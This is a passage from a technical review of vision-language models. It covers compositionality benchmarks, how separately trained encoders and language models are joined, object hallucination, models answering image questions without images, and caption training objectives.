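| Karpathy and Li (2015) | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| CLIP (2021) | 87.7% | 66.9% |
| SigLIP (2023) | 91.0% | 75.3% |
| SigLIP2 (2025) | 95.9% | 85.3% |
| PE-Core-G (2025) | 96.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B (2026) | 97.3% | 87.9% |

The basic method has changed little since CLIP. Mistral's encoder uses CLIP's loss, with a pool of 7.6 billion image-text pairs and about 150,000 pairs in each batch. SigLIP replaces the softmax in that loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair. The Qwen model differs more, because Alibaba made it by retraining a vision-language model to produce embeddings. It had the best average for image retrieval in Mistral's comparison, but Meta's PE-Core-G was better at classifying images, scoring 85.2% on ImageNet against the Qwen model's 79.5%.

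These encoders are much worse at small details. For each of 191 large photographs, the Mistral researchers wrote captions that differ in only one detail, such as whether some distant statues are golden or white. People picked the right caption 98.6% of the time, while every encoder scored within 10 points of chance when given the full photograph. Ordinary retrieval tests would hardly reveal this problem, because they seldom include two captions that differ only in such a small detail.

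### Why matching doesn't require word order

The same gap in the data affects word order. A bag-of-words representation records which words occur but not their order, so it is identical for "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse."

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how much retrieval depends on order. The researchers shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30K captions and had CLIP and three other models match them to images. Most of the models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Performance also dropped little when the researchers cut each photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them.

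They argue that networks ignore word order because the training task doesn't reward learning it. In a random batch, the network has to pick out the caption for a photograph of a horse eating grass from others about kitchens, cars and football matches. A few may mention horses, but hardly any will contain the same words with the roles reversed. A network that ignores order can therefore get a very low loss, and the remaining loss does little to make it learn order.

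If a caption's embedding were just the sum of its word embeddings, "black jacket, blue sky" and "blue jacket, black sky" would have the same embedding, and no image could be closer to one than to the other. Real text encoders do more than add up word embeddings. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that CLIP's image and text embeddings each retain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but that this information is lost when the two are compared.

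### Testing for word order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) wrote 400 examples by hand for *Winoground*, each with two images and two captions made of the same words. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. It earns the group score if it does both, which requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would meet that requirement one time in six.

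| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL (best group score) | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

Some of the examples test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) mentions an analysis in which 19.5% of them required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. But most have neither problem, and the paid workers who set the human scores did well on the examples.

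Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted a larger and more focused test and built ARO, which has more than 50,000 cases. Its relation cases swap the two things in a relation, and its attribution cases swap two properties. Its order cases offer the original caption and four scrambled versions. The researchers also trained a version of CLIP called NegCLIP, adding similar photographs to each batch along with false captions made by swapping words:

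| ARO test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Order (COCO) | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Order (Flickr30K) | 20% | 59% | 91% |

Like the plain pink ladder that the DeepMind researchers placed in a room with a striped one, NegCLIP's false captions make a distinction matter that the learner could otherwise ignore, but they do so within a fixed dataset. Such captions apparently have to be created deliberately, since VSE++, an older model whose loss concentrates on the hardest wrong caption it can find in ordinary data, got a group score of at most 4.5% on Winoground. NegCLIP's gains may be narrower than they look, because it trained on much the same kind of swap that ARO tests.

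### Passing the test without looking

A more basic flaw of ARO is that a model can sometimes choose the right caption without using the image. Given "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", a model with a good language prior, meaning expectations about the text that don't depend on the image, can reject the second as nonsense. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, cite earlier work in which rules that never used the image rivalled CLIP on most tests with one image and two captions. Winoground avoids this problem because it uses two images, and each caption is right for one of them. A model that ignores the images will choose the same caption both times and fail.

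SugarCrepe was meant to fix the one-image format. According to *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026), a language model wrote its false captions, using seven kinds of edit and keeping the text fluent so that a text-only model would do no better than chance. Song and colleagues found that a model can still do well on the edits that add an object or an attribute by preferring the shorter caption, because these edits nearly always make the false caption longer.

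CLIP's accuracy also varies a lot with the type of edit. In their tests, it got 78% of SugarCrepe right overall, but only 67% when the edit replaced a relation and 62% when it swapped two attributes. The overall score overstates how well CLIP handles relations and attributes, because many of the other edits change which things the caption mentions, and CLIP is good at detecting that.

They also used What'sUp, a test with photographs of the same objects in different arrangements. CLIP chose the right caption for both photographs in only 4 of 410 pairs. Their method, which matches individual words to image patches using CLIP's frozen features, raised this to 17, but still failed on 96% of the pairs.

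### Results in 2026

Anudeep and Poddar tested five CLIP and SigLIP encoders on Winoground again, and their group scores were still only 7% to 12%. But they also found that the group score exaggerates the failure. Suppose photograph A scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while photograph B scores 0.25 with its own and 0.22 with the other. Each photograph scores higher with the right caption, but the example still fails because A scores higher than B with both captions, including B's own (0.28 against 0.25).

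Removing the part of each image embedding that it shares with both captions corrects for this. CLIP's group score then rises from 9% to 31%, the same as its text score. The method needs both captions in advance, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for search. When the five encoders only have to choose between the two ways of pairing the images with the captions, they are right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they use some information about word order, but not much.

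Colours are easier for these models. On ColorSwap, where the captions swap the colours of two objects, the largest SigLIP picked the right caption for both images 67% of the time, compared with 37% on Winoground.

Vision-language models that generate text do far better than CLIP, which has a group score of 8% on Winoground. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* reports a group score of 66%, a record for open models in March 2026. Its method combines a vision-language model with a parser that breaks captions into triples of subject, relation and object. Paid workers scored 85.5% in 2022.

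One possible reason is that a vision-language model processes the image and the words together, whereas CLIP's two encoders exchange no information before the final dot product. But that can't be the whole explanation, because VinVL also processed them together in 2022 and scored 14.5%.

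## Does it matter that vision and language are trained separately?

Most of the systems described so far join an image encoder to a separately trained language component. Hermann and colleagues counted this as a difference between captioners and their own agent, whose parts learn together as one network. To find out whether separate training matters, researchers can train the parts together and see what improves, or look for information lost between separately trained parts.

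### What was separate in the early captioners

Karpathy and Li built their system in stages. A convolutional network with about 60 million weights learned the ImageNet categories, then learned to detect 200 kinds of object. The word vectors came from word2vec, which learns from text alone. The alignment model used both, and its matches became the training data for a second network, which wrote the descriptions. If the alignment model had paired "pencil" with a pen, the second network would have learned the mistake, and nothing in its training could have corrected it. Karpathy and Li listed using two separate models as a limitation and called training a single model end to end an open problem.

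Training the word vectors separately made hardly any difference. Karpathy and Li kept the vectors fixed because they worried about overfitting, but the results barely changed when they trained them on captions, even when the vectors started from random values.

The image encoder mattered more. A network that sorts photographs into categories has to give a yellow pencil and a red pencil the same label, so it can discard the colour without making mistakes. A caption generator that receives its features then has to guess the colour. The 2016 *Show and Tell* reported signs of this problem. Its encoder was also first trained on ImageNet, but the researchers then trained it on captions together with the decoder. This raised BLEU-4 by about 1 point, and the captions got more colours right. The researchers had to train the decoder alone first, because the corrections from an untrained decoder ruined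 the encoder. So at least one leading captioner had its vision and language parts trained together before 2017, though only after its encoder had been trained on ImageNet labels.

### Why researchers keep the parts apart

Researchers call this first round pretraining. In 2015 they did it mainly because captions were scarce. The ImageNet categories had about 1.2 million labelled images, more than ten times as many as COCO had for training. A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise a small collection.

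Image-text pairs are now plentiful, but language models learn from trillions of words, most of which don't describe any picture. Training such a model further on short captions could damage what it has learned. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) therefore freezes the weights of both the image encoder and the language model and trains only the small layers between them. The model generalised better to tasks for which it had few or no examples. Freezing also saves a lot of computing.

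### One matrix between two frozen networks

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested how simple the connection between an image encoder and a language model can be. Their method, LiMBeR, freezes both models and trains a single matrix between them on captioned images from the web. The language model is GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and was trained only on text. With CLIP as the encoder, each image becomes 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the matrix converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length of GPT-J's word embeddings. GPT-J then processes the converted vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", as if they were the start of a text, and continues with a caption.

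A matrix can only stretch, rotate and mix the features it receives, so it has little room to store facts about pencils. If the captions are any good, the two networks must already organise things in similar ways. The researchers compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. They also gave the system pictures of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether the caption named the right one:

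| Image encoder | What it learned from | CIDEr on COCO | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random weights | nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | predicting hidden parts of images | 22.3 | 13% |
| ResNet | ImageNet categories | 36.2 | 43% |
| CLIP | images with captions | 54.9 | 59% |

Training the encoder on the captions as well did not improve captioning. The ImageNet encoder scored 36.2 when frozen and 35.3 when tuned. With CLIP, a version that tuned the encoder and added small trainable layers to the language model scored only 47.5 on COCO. It did slightly better at answering questions about images when given four examples (41.5% against 40.3%).

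Earlier exposure to words made a much bigger difference. The encoders in the table also differ in design, but BEIT's own score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 after a round of training on category labels. Without that round, its training had never required it to distinguish animals that look alike but have different names. Its mistakes were still sensible, since the animal it named shared on average 62% of its listed properties with the real one, about the same as for the other two pretrained encoders. On questions about images, however, the system with BEIT's features answered only 31.7% correctly when given four examples, compared with 37.0% for GPT-J without any image.

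Some of the detail in these captions may come from the language model. Merullo and colleagues point out that once the model has written "the beach", it may add someone building a sandcastle simply because the words often go together.

### Do image and text networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation for LiMBeR's success. They conjecture that as image and text networks grow, they converge on which things they treat as similar, because pictures and texts are two views of the same world. If they are right, separate training should matter less with each generation of models.

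Their main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Take a photograph of a pencil and its caption. The image network finds the ten most similar photographs in a collection, and the language network finds the ten most similar captions. If four of the ten belong to the same pairs, the score is 0.4. The final score is the average over all the pairs:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

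where $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$, and $k$ is usually 10.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with the original 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. An image network and a language model scored 0.135, meaning they shared an average of 1.35 out of ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few writing tools, so a pencil would have the same neighbours in both networks because nothing else is closer. In the larger collection, its nearest neighbours in the image network might be pencils lying at the same angle, while those in the language model might be captions about the same brand. The score held steady only when the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the collection, to 1% of its size. They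 conclude that the networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

The scores can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with images or text. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure how high the scores go by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the two spaces as a whole, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this overlap is a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

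Part of the original finding holds up when the captions are better. Koepke and colleagues had found that the advantage of stronger language models levels off among recent ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image network when people had written long, careful captions. With short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26. Agreement between the best image and text networks was a little above 0.3, while two networks of the same kind reached about 0.5. CLIP's jointly trained encoders agreed less than image and text networks that had been trained separately. By this measure, at least, image and text networks don't need joint training to agree as much as CLIP's encoders do.

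Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that image and text representations will never fully agree, because pictures and sentences contain different information. In one example, two city scenes have a similarity of 0.96 in an image network, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44, because one is about red double-decker buses and the other is about an old building with a spire. Conversely, two photographs of small birds on branches have almost identical captions but an image similarity of −0.06.

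They also work out when a matrix can translate perfectly from one space to another. Suppose that among the image vectors, the zebra equals the horse plus stripes. Any matrix $T$ preserves sums, so

$$T(v_{\text{zebra}}) = T(v_{\text{horse}}) + T(v_{\text{stripes}})$$

and the word vectors must obey the same equation. A perfect matrix exists only if every such relation in the first space also holds in the second. The researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies, such as Paris to France and London to the UK. With text embeddings, the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, but with image embeddings this happened less than 45% of the time.

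This is less of a problem for LiMBeR than it sounds. If some relations hold among words but not among pictures, no matrix can map words to pictures perfectly. But a captioner needs a matrix that maps from pictures to words, and it can write good captions even if that mapping is imperfect.

### What gets lost at the join

An imperfect connection could still lose things that the image encoder had captured. The obvious check is to give a vision-language model and its own encoder the same task. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, did this with LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder and a language model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

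| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP encoder alone, choosing the closest category name | 74.8% |
| LLaVA, naming the object freely | 22.8% |
| LLaVA, best result when scoring every category name | 47.6% |
| Simple classifier trained on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% |
| LLaVA after training its connector on ImageNet | 85.7% |

The second row may understate LLaVA's accuracy a little, since the model may give a correct name that differs from the expected one. But even when the researchers calculated the probability LLaVA assigned to each category name, which is close to what CLIP does, LLaVA was still far less accurate than its own encoder. The classifier in the fourth row shows that the information was still there in the model's last layer, but LLaVA couldn't turn it into the right word.

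Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. LLaVA did better on categories that appeared more often in its image-text training, and the gap closed when they trained the connector on ImageNet pictures paired with their category names. Gideoni and colleagues report that, in the extreme case, a joined model can fail to recognise something that never appears in the paired data, even when its encoder and language model have each learned about it separately. The encoder may distinguish pencils from pens, and the language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about pencils, but the joined model can still fail to connect the two without paired examples.

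In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) looked beyond naming to tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. Several open models fell to near chance on tasks that their encoders handled well, even though the encoders' features remained usable throughout the language model. Tuning the language model helped more than separately tuning the encoder or the connector. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) also found that a simple classifier on the encoder's features was at least 99.47% accurate at tasks the full models often failed, such as counting how many times two lines cross.

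These classifiers have an advantage because they train on many labelled examples of the exact task. They show that the information is present, but not that ordinary training would have taught the language model to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect classifiers and still attributes most errors to unused information. On questions about attributes such as colour, material and shape, it estimates that the model had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of a Qwen model's errors (lower bound 61.0%).

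*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. Vision-language models do much better with things that have names than with nameless shapes, even when their features contain enough information about both. They seem to convert the picture into words early on and then work with the words, which helps with a pencil but not with an unfamiliar squiggle. But the language model can make up for weaknesses in the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers reduced how much context the image features contained, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

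Separately trained parts therefore lose something when engineers join them. But the ImageNet gap closed without any change to the encoder or the language model, so that part of the loss came from too little training on pairs, and fixing it did not require training the two together from the start.

### Training everything together

Current models often combine separate and joint training. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model. The Qwen team first trained only the connector between them, then trained all the parts together.

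A native multimodal model learns from images and text together, starting from random weights. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University, tested how well this works by training 457 models. Most had between 0.3 and 4 billion weights. The training data was mainly captioned images and web documents that mix images with text.

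They compared two designs. In late fusion, a separate image encoder processes the picture before the language part receives it. In early fusion there is no image encoder. A single matrix converts each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a vector, and one network processes these vectors together with the text. Both designs improved at almost the same rate, with the loss following

$$L \propto C^{-0.049}$$

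where $C$ is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Early fusion did slightly better in small models and used less memory. After further training on instructions, it averaged 47.6% on five question-answering tests, against 46.8% for late fusion.

That comparison concerns the network's architecture, since both designs learned everything jointly. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful for the question of separate training. The researchers took a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, continued its training with images, and compared it with a model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but could need up to 1 trillion on text and mixed documents. The advantage from text pretraining was therefore temporary, and it lasted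 longest on the data that relied most on language.

The head start gives a company that already has a good language model a strong reason to use it. Shukor and colleagues think that native training could be cheaper overall for a company starting from scratch. Their largest models were small by current standards, and they didn't test whether native models make better use of what they encode. If Gideoni and colleagues are right that the mismatch comes from the data, joint training may reduce the mismatch but not remove it.

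Meanwhile, agents have moved towards the captioners' way of training. Many successors of the 2017 agent start with a model already trained on fixed datasets of images and text. Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 builds on Gemini. Vision-language-action models, which output movements for a robot or a game character, start from vision-language models whose encoders and language models were often pretrained separately. A captioner and a robot may now contain the same image encoder and language model, so separate training no longer distinguishes captioners from agents.

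## What do captioning models learn from a fixed dataset, and what do they miss?

The second difference Hermann and colleagues describe is that captioners learn from fixed datasets. What a captioner can learn therefore depends on what other people photographed and wrote, and on what the training objective rewards.

### What the objective rewards

Captioning models usually train by maximum likelihood, making the human captions as probable as possible. Under this objective, the ideal network gives each caption the probability that an annotator would write it, so accuracy is rewarded only to the extent that annotators are accurate. If seven in ten annotators would call the object on the notebook a pencil and three would call it a pen, the ideal probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, even if the object is certainly a pencil.

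Much of a caption is also predictable without the picture. Take the ten-word caption "there is a pencil lying on top of a notebook". Suppose that eight of the words follow from ordinary English and the habits of caption writers, so a trained network gives each of them a probability of 0.9 with or without the image. Only "pencil" and "notebook" depend on the picture. A network that ignores the image gives each of these a probability of 0.1, and one that uses it gives them 0.8. The first row of the table shows an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the 8,791 words of the COCO vocabulary:

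| Network | Loss on the eight words | Loss on "pencil" and "notebook" | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73 | 18 | 9.1 |
| Uses only the words so far | 0.84 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
| Also uses the image | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

About 95% of the total improvement comes from learning how captions are usually worded, and the rest comes from using the image. Training still pushes the model to use the image, because "pencil" and "notebook" make up most of the loss that remains in the second row. But a captioner can reach a very low average loss while still mostly guessing its nouns.

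Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove a general version of this for models that answer questions about images. Write $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, the two models have nearly the same loss, and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

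### Objects that aren't there

A captioner that relies too much on its language prior will mention things because they usually appear in such captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often this happens. Their measure, CHAIR, covers the 80 kinds of object that annotators had outlined in the COCO photographs. An object counts as hallucinated if the caption mentions it but neither the outlines nor the human captions do. The measure has two versions:

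$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The tested captioners hallucinated objects in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions. One model described a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. The object that nearly all the models hallucinated most was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "on top of".

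To find out where the errors came from, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes that the text-only model would make. The researchers also tracked one captioner's errors through training and found that they resembled the text-only model's errors at first and later looked more like the image model's. This order fits the calculation above, where most of the early gains come from language.

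Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. If each object has a 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, while a description with 20 objects has a 64% chance. The paper's scores on the second version of CHAIR therefore aren't directly comparable with those in Rohrbach's study.

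### Answering without the image

Datasets of questions about images have the same weakness. In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photographs and seldom asked about things that weren't there.

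Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. As with Winoground's paired images, a model that ignores the image must get at least one of the two wrong. The table compares a text-only model with the winner of a 2016 question-answering competition:

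| | Original training and test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Competition winner | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

On the original test, the text-only model got four-fifths of the winner's score. Training on balanced data improved the winner's score, partly because the balanced set had about twice as many examples. With a balanced training set of the original size, the winner scored 56.1%.

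Much stronger models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories and sent them to leading models of late 2025 without an image. They counted an answer as a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing any doubt. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added instructions commonly used in evaluations.

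The researchers also ran six standard tests of image and video understanding without the pictures. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. These figures overstate how much the models could work out from the text, because they include lucky guesses. On one test with four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, but random guessing would give 25%.

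In a stronger result, researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray dataset, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how that dataset's questions and answers were written, which provide no information about a patient's lungs.

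They then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. On a microscopy test, this cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with images from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Since all three models had answered the remaining questions wrong without images, the below-chance score suggests that GPT-5.1 often repeated its wrong answer even with the image.

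Models can score much lower when the questions change. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini based three on the original question or on smaller questions about what the image shows, and the fourth on the image alone. All eleven tested models did worst on the fourth kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3% on the original questions but 35.9% on these, and the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

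Without images, six open models scored only 1% to 9%, and hardly better on the original questions, so most of their normal accuracy depended on the images. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had been guessing from the wording. The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers for the fourth kind. Singla and colleagues provide better evidence that these models use images than that they ignore them, though how well a model can score without using images depends heavily on the test.

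Mirages might also occur when the model does receive an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside open models. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. Rewording a question sometimes changed the label, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

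Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart. On these pairs, they were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92% and 77%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, while in others it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They haven't tested this by intervening in the models. Their labels are also imperfect, since a model that guesses correctly without an image might give the same answer when shown the image because the image confirms the guess.

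Ahmed and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, which is that ordinary training data contains no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them. They paired each of 3,000 questions with its real image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and an unrelated image. Models were supposed to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the share of mirages on these inputs was between 45% and 88% before training and between 3% and 18% after. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also declined some questions they should have answered, between 3.5% and 25% of them in four training runs of one model.

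This remedy is also a fixed dataset, as are the photographs that Goyal's workers picked and the false captions used to train NegCLIP. In all three cases, people added the contrast that the original collection lacked, and the learner did not help choose it.

### When the image contradicts the expectation

Withholding the image shows what a model does with no evidence, but an image that contradicts the model's expectations is a better test of its prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, assembled 2,320 such conflicts, including a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A conflict counted for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer, here a parrot, when it had no image. On the main set of about 400 conflicts, eleven open models preferred the answer shown in the image between 64% and 82% of the time. The prior therefore causes many errors, but the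 models usually follow the image when it is clear.

The researchers blurred the images or added noise, and fitted a simple model to the results:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \log \tau - b\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ measures the clarity of the image, $\pi$ measures the strength of the prior, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. For blur, $\tau = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of blur. In LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31. If the model would give the answer supported by the image 73% of the time when the picture is sharp, a blur of $\sigma = 10$ lowers the right-hand side by about 1.4 and reduces that figure to about 39%.

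Both effects were reliable in ten of the eleven models, with no detectable interaction between them, so blur hurt whether the prior was weak or strong. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so the formula describes two general tendencies but predicts single answers poorly.

The object that contradicted the prior mattered most in the image. Blurring the eagle made the expected answer more likely, while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the models' layers, information about the object reached the position where the answer is produced. Disabling 20 attention heads, which each compute one set of attention weights, switched some answers from matching the image to matching the prior. Strengthening the heads corrected at most a third of the answers that had matched the prior. Sharpening the object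 didn't help, which suggests that poor picture quality wasn't the main problem.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, found a related failure when models had to fill in a missing word in a caption. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may answer "volleyball". In cases like this, where a model followed its prior rather than the picture, the four models still confirmed 64% to 93% of the time that the correct answer (here soccer) was in the picture. But they rejected the false alternatives, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time.

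Fang and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the evidence but their prior overrides it, which fits the earlier finding that vision-language models leave encoded information unused. A tendency to answer "yes" could also explain part of the gap, because the right answer was always "yes" for questions about what is in the picture and always "no" for questions about false alternatives.

### What captions leave out

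Some failures come from gaps in the dataset rather than from how a model weighs its evidence. A captioner trained only on COCO can't learn the name of an object that no COCO caption mentions. The nocaps benchmark, released in 2018, tests captioners on photographs that include nearly 400 kinds of object that are rare or absent in those captions. Rohrbach and colleagues ran a smaller test by removing some objects from the training data. One captioner then hallucinated an object in 12.1% of its captions, up from 8.4%. The rate also rose, to 11.3%, when familiar objects appeared in new combinations.

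Web-scale training has made this gap much smaller, since billions of image-text pairs include names for most things. It helps less with what people don't bother to mention. Someone who photographs a ripe banana will probably write "a banana", but is more likely to mention the colour of a green one. Researchers call this reporting bias. A learner that relied on the captions alone could conclude that bananas are often green. It can correct this from the pixels, but only if it has learned from some captions which pixels "yellow" refers to.

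The absence of a word from a caption is also ambiguous. If the caption for a photograph of a desk doesn't mention a pencil, there may be no pencil, or the annotator may have thought it unimportant. The COCO instructions told workers to leave out unimportant details, so the second case must be common. Maximum likelihood training lowers the probability of "pencil" in both cases. The network therefore learns what is worth mentioning along with what is there, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

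The choice of photographs also introduces bias. The workers who helped balance the VQA dataset often couldn't find a suitable second photograph for questions about the colour of a banana, because nearly all the bananas were yellow. Medical images have the opposite problem, since people tend to collect and discuss the ones that show disease. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result. Ahmed and colleagues think the model fills in the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question in its training data, though they haven't tested this directly.

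### Continuing its own sentences

A dataset of human captions also doesn't include the model's own mistakes. The model learns only to continue captions that humans began, so when it has to continue its own words, a sentence that starts badly may be unlike anything it trained on. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) lists this problem, known as exposure bias, as one of two basic limitations of ordinary caption training. The other is that predicting human words doesn't directly improve the scores researchers use to judge captions.

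Rohrbach and colleagues tested how a wrong word affects the rest of a caption by blocking a captioner from naming objects that weren't in the picture and comparing its sentences with the unblocked ones. The two versions were identical up to the first hallucinated object, but after it the remaining words differed 47.3% of the time. A hallucinated cat could lead to a hallucinated chair, and a dog to a frisbee. Such errors can build up over a long sequence, which matters even more for an agent whose mistakes also change what it observes.

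The 2016 *Show and Tell* used one remedy, scheduled sampling, which gradually switches the network to its own words during training. This gets the network used to its mistakes, but the target is still the annotator's next word, so the network doesn't learn how best to continue what it has written. If the human caption is "a pencil on a desk" and the network has written "a desk", the next target is still "on", although "with" would make a better sentence ("a desk with a pencil").

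Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced word-by-word targets with a score for the whole caption. The network writes two captions for the same image, one by sampling and one by greedy search, and CIDEr scores both against the human captions. If the sampled caption scores higher, training makes its words more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network* (2019) gives the gradient for the score $u_t$ of the word sampled at step $t$. In the notation of *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network*, slightly simplified, it is

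$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_t} \approx \big(r(S) - r(\hat S)\big)\big(p(s_t) - 1\big)$$

where $r(S)$ is the reward of the sampled caption, $r(\hat S)$ that of the greedy one and $p(s_t)$ the probability of the sampled word.

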